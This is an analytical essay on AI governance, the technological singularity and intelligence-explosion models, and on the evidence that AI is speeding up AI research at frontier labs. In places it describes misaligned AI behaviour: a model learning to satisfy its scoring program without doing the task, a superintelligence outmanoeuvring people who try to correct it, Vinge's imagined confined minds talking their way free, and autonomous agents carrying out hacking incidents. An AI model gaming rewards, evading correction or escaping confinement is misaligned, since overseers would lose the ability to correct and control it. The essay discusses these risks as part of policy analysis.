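# Whether Present AI Governance Practices Shape the Path toward Superintelligence

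## The question and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction. Most accounts of how it would happen involve superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good connected the two in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion.

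For decades, superintelligence was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers, but legislators now discuss it too. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to outline a law that would limit how fast AI systems may help build their successors. Representative Greg Casar replied the same night that a slowdown was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Researchers who fear a rogue superintelligence used to place it perhaps a decade away and now speak of the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). These researchers are a small group, and many of their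 premises are still disputed.

The causal question behind the political argument is whether anything companies and governments do now can affect how superintelligence arrives, or if it arrives at all.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its models go through several steps before public release, and a rule that applies to one step may not affect the others.

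The process starts with pre-training. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pre-training, the network predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text and other data, and a training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. At the largest scale, this takes tens of thousands of machines. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a review of research up to January 2023, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) trace the big improvements in AI to growth in computing power. A government can restrict pre-training by denying a developer the chips, and a company can postpone its own. Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027.

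A pre-trained network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a human judge scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits tasks whose results a computer can check, so it has produced large gains in coding and mathematics but has had more difficulty with work whose success is hard to define. MIT Technology Review drew this contrast in an article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

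Testing follows training, although in practice the two overlap. Staff and outside evaluators try to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it would escape human control. The major developers already test before release. The newsletter writer thezvi agrees that they do in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that a bad result has any consequences.

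Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Much of this use involves agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued its median researcher's use of such agents at $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. A law that covers only products on the market does not cover internal deployment, where one model helps to build the next.

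Finally, release opens the model to customers. They usually reach it through a service on the developer's servers, which the developer can restrict or withdraw. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Amodei's proposed law would move official checks earlier than release. According to Diario TI's summary, companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and regulators could block training runs and internal use as well as launches.

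### Self-improvement, alignment and two kinds of risk

Recursive self-improvement, in the wide sense OpenAI uses, is any process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. In *full* recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The wide form is already happening at several companies. The full form has not happened yet, and it would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each generation of models took less time to develop than the one before. It might not, because research problems might grow harder as fast as the tools for solving them improve.

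Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. It can fail without anything like malice in the system, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model that finds a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the job will learn to do that. A programmer can notice and repair this defect in a coding assistant. The worry is that a superintelligent system with such a defect could outmanoeuvre the people who try to correct it.

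That worry concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed comparatively few.

Responsible AI aims to manage harms from AI now in use, such as bias, privacy loss, error and misuse. Leech and colleagues mention systems that appear to reproduce racial bias when used to assess people for credit, employment or release from prison, and object-recognition software that works better on items from wealthy households than on items from poor ones. Their list of ten hard problems has separate entries for alignment and for socially responsible deployment.

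Standards bodies have turned responsible AI into routine procedures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. A bank applying it to a lending model would put named people in charge of the model's risks (govern), work out whom the model could harm and how (map), compare its error rates across groups of applicants (measure), and repair the model, limit its use or withdraw it (manage). The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, specifies what an organisation's management system for AI must contain, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. Neither document is about superintelligence, but both could still affect it indirectly if the habits and institutions they create carry over to more capable systems.

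### Four kinds of governance practice

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe's definition of AI governance as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI is built and deployed. This definition would include a subsidy for faster development. Answering the question requires a narrower definition, so here a governance practice means any rule or routine that constrains how people build or use AI. Such practices differ in who imposes them and who can undo them.

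One example of company policy is Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Mother Jones reports that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, are to receive such access. The arrangement depends on the company's consent. thezvi praises the commitment but finds that evaluators have so far received less than the full access it promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

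California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, and to report serious incidents to the state. A company cannot repeal the law, though it may comply narrowly. Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, which thezvi takes as evidence that a developer could submit one document to the regulator and follow another.

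*Trade control.* Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the scope of the restrictions several times. Drawing on earlier work on computing power, Kembery explains that chips attract regulators because they are physical objects that an authority can detect, count and withhold, and because very few firms can make them. His own thesis is that controlling chips will become less effective if developers learn to train dangerous models on modest amounts of hardware.

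*Agreement between states.* In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The hotline would let the two governments warn each other, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

Some arrangements fall between these kinds. A president and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September 2026, but the companies' commitments in it are voluntary, so its effect is closer to that of company policy than that of law.

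### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The measurements that developers and evaluators published in autumn 2026 show AI systems doing a fast-growing but very uneven share of AI research, and none of them shows a superintelligence.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company's estimates vary widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring a training run but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that serves a finished model to users.

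Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic as outside evaluators to measure the effect of such help. They concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. According to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so readers have to take much of the finding on trust. Anthropic's staff also told METR that research there advances mainly through people working with AI assistance, and less through AI working alone. METR's finding is therefore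 a case of recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, but well short of the full sense.

The most widely quoted measure is METR's 50% time horizon. METR gives models a set of software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's horizon is how long people take on the tasks that it solves 50% of the time. According to MIT Technology Review, the horizon has doubled about every four months. But equal doublings need not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for a machine. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

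*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of real research task its agents can complete reliably grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while actual work is messy. His objection mainly affects forecast dates, because OpenAI's figures, which come from actual work, still doubled in seven months for tasks of two to four hours.

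### The question and four answers to it

The path toward superintelligence includes whether and when anyone builds it, who builds it, whether adequate safeguards exist beforehand or only afterwards, and who has oversight. The question is whether any governance practice now in force or under serious discussion changes at least one of these.

It is difficult to compare what happens with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic's six-week delay changes the date of one company's training run, but it changes the path toward superintelligence only if rivals do not move ahead in the meantime, or if Anthropic uses the weeks to make safeguards that would otherwise have come too late. An observer can confirm the delay today, but its effect on the path is harder to establish because it depends on future events and on what would have happened without the delay, which nobody can observe.

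Amodei thinks choices made now largely determine the size of the risk. He rejects the view that AI development is a throw of dice with fixed odds. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called as early as September for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts without showing that careful work can make the danger small.

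The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that competition overrides rules, because every advance in automation gives so great an advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that only a prohibition would make a difference, and they argue for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes a similar view in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing pacing to driving somewhat more slowly through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop.

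Critics of superintelligence talk reply that the singularity is speculation and a poor guide to policy. For instance, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argued that governments should prepare to withstand a range of harms instead of building policy around one imagined event.

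## What "singularity" means and in what sense it is uncontrollable

The usual definition of the singularity combines ideas that different writers introduced at different times. Some of these writers were hardly concerned with control. The claim that the singularity is uncontrollable can therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

### The original definitions

The earliest passage that later writers cite comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster changes in technology and ways of life, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x, whose value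 grows without limit as x approaches zero. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or a loss of control.

In 1965, Good added the ultraintelligent machine, which he described as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations sometimes drop this condition. Good therefore treated control as an open question that depended on the machine. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

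*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Such intelligence could arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely linked to computers, or through improvements to the human brain. Vinge expected these minds to create still more intelligent ones on an even shorter time scale, and he called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He also described a limit on foresight, writing that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were running into what he called an opaque wall across the future. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

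The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized trends rather than minds. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil believes progress in computing follows regular curves, and he uses them to date the event. An encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong gives his date as 2045.

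In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that if there is, AI above human level will follow, and that if that happens, AI far above human level will follow. The second step needs what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that its users can keep improving to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples included disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention, so his argument allows for people deliberately preventing the singularity.

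### Nine meanings and three schools

The philosopher Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
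- an inflexion point, at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any writers think plausible

Some of these meanings are nearly opposites. An intelligence explosion is the start of very rapid change, while an inflexion point is where that change begins to slow. D. J. LePoire, whom Sandberg cites, fitted an S-shaped curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, so in the inflexion sense physics went through its singularity a century ago. The meanings also differ in scale, from one system to the whole economy, and in duration, from hours to centuries.

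Yudkowsky grouped the main positions into three schools in an essay first published on the blog of his institute, MIRI (2007). Each school makes a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, makes the core claim that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when a technology will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which follows Vinge, makes the core claim that minds smarter than ours would make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart as it is. The Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, makes the core claim that minds able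 to improve intelligence create a positive feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and assume that smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. The Event Horizon school would say that such a forecast is impossible to make, while the Intelligence Explosion school would say that it underestimates the pace of progress, because machines would be doing the research at machine speed once that AI arrived.

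The popular definition of "singularity" combines conflicting views. The idea that the future is "beyond prediction" comes from the Event Horizon school, but the dates that usually accompany it, such as 2045, come from people who think the future is predictable.

### Five senses of "uncontrollable"

"Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a process can't be predicted, stopped, steered or reversed, or that particular AI systems escape the control of the people who run them.

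Unpredictability is a limit on what people can know, and Vinge's opaque wall describes the singularity in this sense. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person would have to play chess at its level. But its operators could have switched it off at any time, so they controlled a machine whose moves they could not foresee. Kurzweil considers at least the date of the singularity predictable.

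A process is unstoppable if nobody can prevent it from starting or halt it afterwards. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, competition will bring it about whatever laws governments pass. Good made the weaker claim that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built. Chalmers allowed that the singularity might be prevented. Yudkowsky describes a chain reaction that would be very hard to halt once it had begun, but he campaigns for an international ban, which makes sense only if governments can still prevent it from starting.

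A process is unsteerable if people cannot change its direction or result, even when they see it coming. This is the most natural reading of Vinge's "beyond any hope of control", which he applied to the runaway itself, after superhuman minds have taken over the work. Chalmers placed the chance to steer before that point. According to LessWrong's summary, he concluded that people must build the right values into the first AI systems.

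Kurzweil uses the word *irreversible*, which also fits Ulam's recollection of human affairs that could not continue as before. But an irreversible change can still be controlled. For example, governments planned for years to eradicate smallpox permanently, and the World Health Organization's campaign had done so by 1980.

The fifth sense concerns control of particular machines, which Good had in mind when he asked for a docile machine. Vinge thought confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners whose captors think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also thought building in strict rules would fail, because the rules would make a machine less capable than those without them, and competitors would prefer the dangerous, unrestricted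 machines.

An AI system can escape control without a singularity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in 2026 carried out by autonomous AI agents. People could investigate these incidents afterwards and change how they ran the agents. If a superintelligence escaped, they might not get that chance, and in that case a loss of control in the fifth sense would bring about the other four.

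### The growth equation

Whether progress runs away depends on how strongly intelligence contributes to its own growth. A simple equation expresses this:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, treated as a single number, and dI/dt is its growth rate. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p measures the feedback, or how much faster growth becomes as I rises. Sandberg discusses the same equation with knowledge in place of intelligence.

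Doubling times show the difference that p makes. Let I start at 1 and let k be 1 per year.

- With p = 1/2, the first three doublings take about 10, 14 and 20 months. Intelligence keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.
- With p = 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months. This is exponential growth.
- With p = 2, the first three doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and I becomes infinite after exactly one year.

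Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter whenever p is above 1. The value of I then becomes infinite after 1/(k(p−1)) years. This happens even when p = 1.1, although it takes ten years.

Nobody knows the value of p for AI research. Kurzweil, in a discussion that Sandberg quotes, found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 in theory. In Kurzweil's own model, the growth rate rises exponentially, which is extremely fast but never reaches infinity. Sandberg objects that computing resources in this model grow on a fixed schedule. If growing knowledge also added to those resources, as it plausibly would by making the economy richer, growth would again reach infinity. He also describes economic models in which past innovation and capital together cause explosive growth, although neither would alone.

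There is also evidence for a low exponent. Rescher's law, a rule of thumb about scientific productivity, holds that the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of investment. Exponentially growing spending would then produce first-rate findings at a constant rate.

Early data may not show whether growth will become infinite in a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared feedback rules that differ very little. If growth is proportional to I·(1 + log I), it is enormously fast but I stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, I becomes infinite in a finite time. Starting from the same level, the second curve stays below the first for roughly 70% of the time it takes to reach infinity, so an observer during that period would probably pick the wrong curve as the dangerous one.

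No real quantity becomes infinite. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two millennia of human population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The curve had described population growth well for a long time, but it could not be used to predict what would end the trend. According to Sandberg, the data stopped fitting it around 1970. Sandberg compares such infinities to those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory no longer applies and something it left out takes over.

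### Generations that take half as long

The runaway is easier to picture as a series of AI generations, each of which designs the next. Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and every later one takes half as long as its predecessor. The total in months is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 / (1 − 1/2) = 12

An unlimited number of generations would fit into one year. If each generation doubles intelligence, the equation with p = 2 describes this process.

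The series is weakest in its later terms, where the tenth generation would take less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. At present a large training run takes weeks or months. Developers must also run experiments to find out which changes work, and an experiment that requires a week of training takes that long whoever designs it.

Suppose that no generation can take less than one month. The series becomes 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month for each later generation. Twelve generations now take 19.5 months, and there is no date by which all generations are complete. A legally required waiting period between generations would have the same effect. Even with a one-month minimum, intelligence would still double every month, which is far faster than any institution is used to.

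The total time also depends on how long each generation takes relative to the last. If each takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is 60 months instead of 12. If good ideas become so hard to find that each generation takes 10% longer than the last, the total grows without limit and there is no explosion, even though AI is doing all the research.

Work that AI does not speed up sets a different kind of limit. METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that if a strict bottleneck lies outside coding, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would only double the project's speed. The ceiling rises when AI learns to do the remaining work. Kwa says his modelling assumptions are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

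Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training AI, and the delay is the time it takes to train a new model. In the second loop, AI improves chip design. In the third, it improves chip production, where the delays are longest because someone has to build new factories. Forethought expects developers to automate the software loop first. If software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, the slowness of building factories offers little protection. Otherwise, the explosion has to wait for physical industry, and outsiders will have more time to notice and respond.

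### How far AI speeds up AI research

Estimates of how strong the feedback is today depend partly on how it is measured. The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. It draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

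Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. According to Infobae, METR sees possible errors in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look fast by comparison. The estimate could also prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

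AI is probably the main cause of the acceleration, but this is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used in training, does not explain it. Lorica adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI's share seems to have grown over the year.

Anthropic's employees believe the effect on their own work is much larger. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated half that gain from a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, questioning what employees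 had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

The polls and METR's estimate need not conflict. If employees were 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that goes into a new model, and the rest went no faster, the model would take about half as long to develop. Because of Kwa's ceiling, a huge speedup for individuals can produce only a modest one for the company.

Anthropic's account has been somewhat more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the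 indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The main question for an intelligence explosion is whether the speed-up was a single step or will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But he adds few models, and three of them finished training only between July and October. Sam McCandlish,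 an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the hope that the series will soon stop on its own. However, METR is not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

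Anthropic also publishes an index of automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used its own models to rate Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects from this data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months is a short period on which to base such a forecast, and the remaining tasks are likely to be the ones that AI finds hardest. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

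Data from the wider industry also show acceleration, but with a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. It compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new type of model can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. Naam's objection that benchmarks favour tidy tasks applies to these measures as much as to METR's chart.

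### Has the singularity begun?

Several heads of AI companies have said or suggested that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the world had entered the singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks more cautiously of its "foothills".

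On the weakest definitions they are right, but the same was true long ago, so these definitions give no reason to single out 2025 or 2026. Technology was already accelerating in the nineteenth century. Technology that helps to make better technology is not new either, and in 1993 Vinge counted computer-aided design as an early form of automated intellectual work.

The intelligence explosion is a harder test because it requires a sustained sequence in which each round of improvement leads to a faster one. METR's finding is consistent with the beginning of such a sequence, but also with a single doubling of speed that then levels off. People still direct the research. "Foothills" fits this evidence better than Altman's and Musk's claims do, although the word presupposes that much larger changes lie ahead. Altman himself called the present feedback a larval version of recursive self-improvement,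 which is a much weaker claim than his opening sentence.

If the singularity means the arrival of superintelligence, it has not begun, because no such system exists. It has not begun in Vinge's sense either, as a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. Altman's essay predicted what AI would probably do in 2026 and 2027, which would be impossible for someone past an event horizon. Forecasters make mistakes, and thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, but an error of that size is far from complete ignorance of the future.

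Economic growth also shows no sign of a singularity so far. The economist Robin Hanson, in work that Sandberg summarises, found that the world economy doubled far more quickly in the farming era than in the hunting era, and far more quickly again in the industrial era. He calculated that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to months. At its recent growth rate, the world economy takes about two decades to double. Ulam's test gives the same result, since human affairs continue in a form that he would recognise.

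AI development is still stoppable in some respects. A developer can delay a step in the process if it wants to, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pre-training run.

### Why "uncontrollable" does not mean that governance is pointless

Some people reason that AI governance must fail because it is an attempt at control, and the singularity is by definition beyond human control.

The definition of the singularity leaves open whether AI progress will ever reach such a point, because a definition cannot show that the thing it defines will ever exist. For example, an untreatable infection is by definition one that medicine cannot treat, but a doctor cannot learn from this whether the next patient has one, or whether clean instruments could prevent it.

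The inference also leaves out when control is lost. On Vinge's account, this happens when superhuman minds take over the work of progress. Until then, people do that work, or at least direct it, and can influence how the runaway begins. Vinge wrote in the same essay that even the largest avalanche starts with small things, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He thought some starting conditions would be less harmful to humanity than others.

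He acknowledged that his comparison has a limit, since it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. This unpredictability is a practical problem for governance because a government that cannot foresee the results of a rule may choose a bad one. But some effects are easier to foresee than others. For example, it is much easier to know that outside evaluators will have access to a model before it trains its successor than to know what a superintelligence will do.

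The pessimistic conclusion follows only if all starting conditions lead to the same result. If every route led to the same kind of superintelligence with the same goals, early choices could affect the date and little else. The definition of the singularity gives no reason to believe that all routes do lead there. Sandberg leaves open whether, in major transitions generally, similar circumstances would produce similar or different forms of organisation. Vinge thought laws would fail because of competition, which is a claim about how people behave, and evidence can count for or against it.

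Even models in which growth becomes infinite contain quantities that people can change. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model starts when machines reach roughly human ability and join human researchers in improving AI. One of its variables is spending on AI. In Sandberg's figures, the runaway takes less than five years at one level of spending, about 11 years at a tenth of that level, and more than 21 years at a hundredth.

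The timing of a rule matters as much as its strength. In the growth equation with p = 2 and k = 1, intelligence becomes infinite after 12 months. A rule that halves k from the beginning delays this by a year. If the same rule takes effect after ten and a half months, when intelligence has doubled three times, the delay is only six weeks.

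## Whether to separate the singularity from existential risk and from responsible use of today's AI

The best-known warnings about AI combine the singularity and existential risk in one story. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines two of them: Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. He finds the same three steps in both: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence, and lethal misalignment. Any of these steps might not happen, so a singularity need not end in disaster. An existential catastrophe could also happen in some other way.

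The debate over separating superintelligence from the responsible use of today's AI is mainly about which should get attention, money and legislation. Almost everyone accepts that a biased lending model and a rogue superintelligence are different problems.

### A singularity without a catastrophe, and the reverse

Kurzweil expects a happy singularity, in which people merge with their machines and so become more intelligent along with the technology. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines people in the 2030s who have far more intelligence and energy available to them, and who still love their families and swim in lakes. For this to happen, developers would have to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. A benign singularity is therefore conceivable, but these descriptions give no reason to think it likely.

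An engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation even if no one ever builds a superintelligence. Someone would need a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than natural ones, the skill to make it and the will to release it. Ordinary AI might help with the design. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites a 2022 study in which a company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, investigated whether machine learning could help design poisons resembling the nerve agent VX. Nerve agents don't spread from person to person, so the study didn't test pandemic risk, but it shows that dangerous misuse of AI doesn't require superintelligence. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century as 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI.

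These cases show that each event can happen without the other. They do not show that the probability of one is unrelated to the probability of the other, as some invented numbers make clear. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a singularity this century, a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if it happens, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is then

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 6.6%

and about three-quarters of it comes from the singularity. Now suppose that better safeguards reduce the 25% to 1%, perhaps because well-aligned AI also produces vaccines quickly. The total falls to 1.8%, which is slightly less than the 2% risk in a world with no singularity at all. In the first case, preventing the singularity would be a very effective way to reduce existential risk, and in the second case it would make matters a little worse. The definitions of the two terms cannot settle which case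 is closer to the truth.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which AI systems never seize power and their abilities never suddenly jump. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three have always needed human work and thought. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order.

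AI could remove this need. If it does a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to produce what people want. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

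A remedy in one area can cause problems in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the state for their living when it no longer needed their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have the money to influence politics and public opinion.

The process could end in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps even rich, but lose any real say over the economy or the government. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues believe relative disempowerment could be permanent, and would then be an existential catastrophe too.

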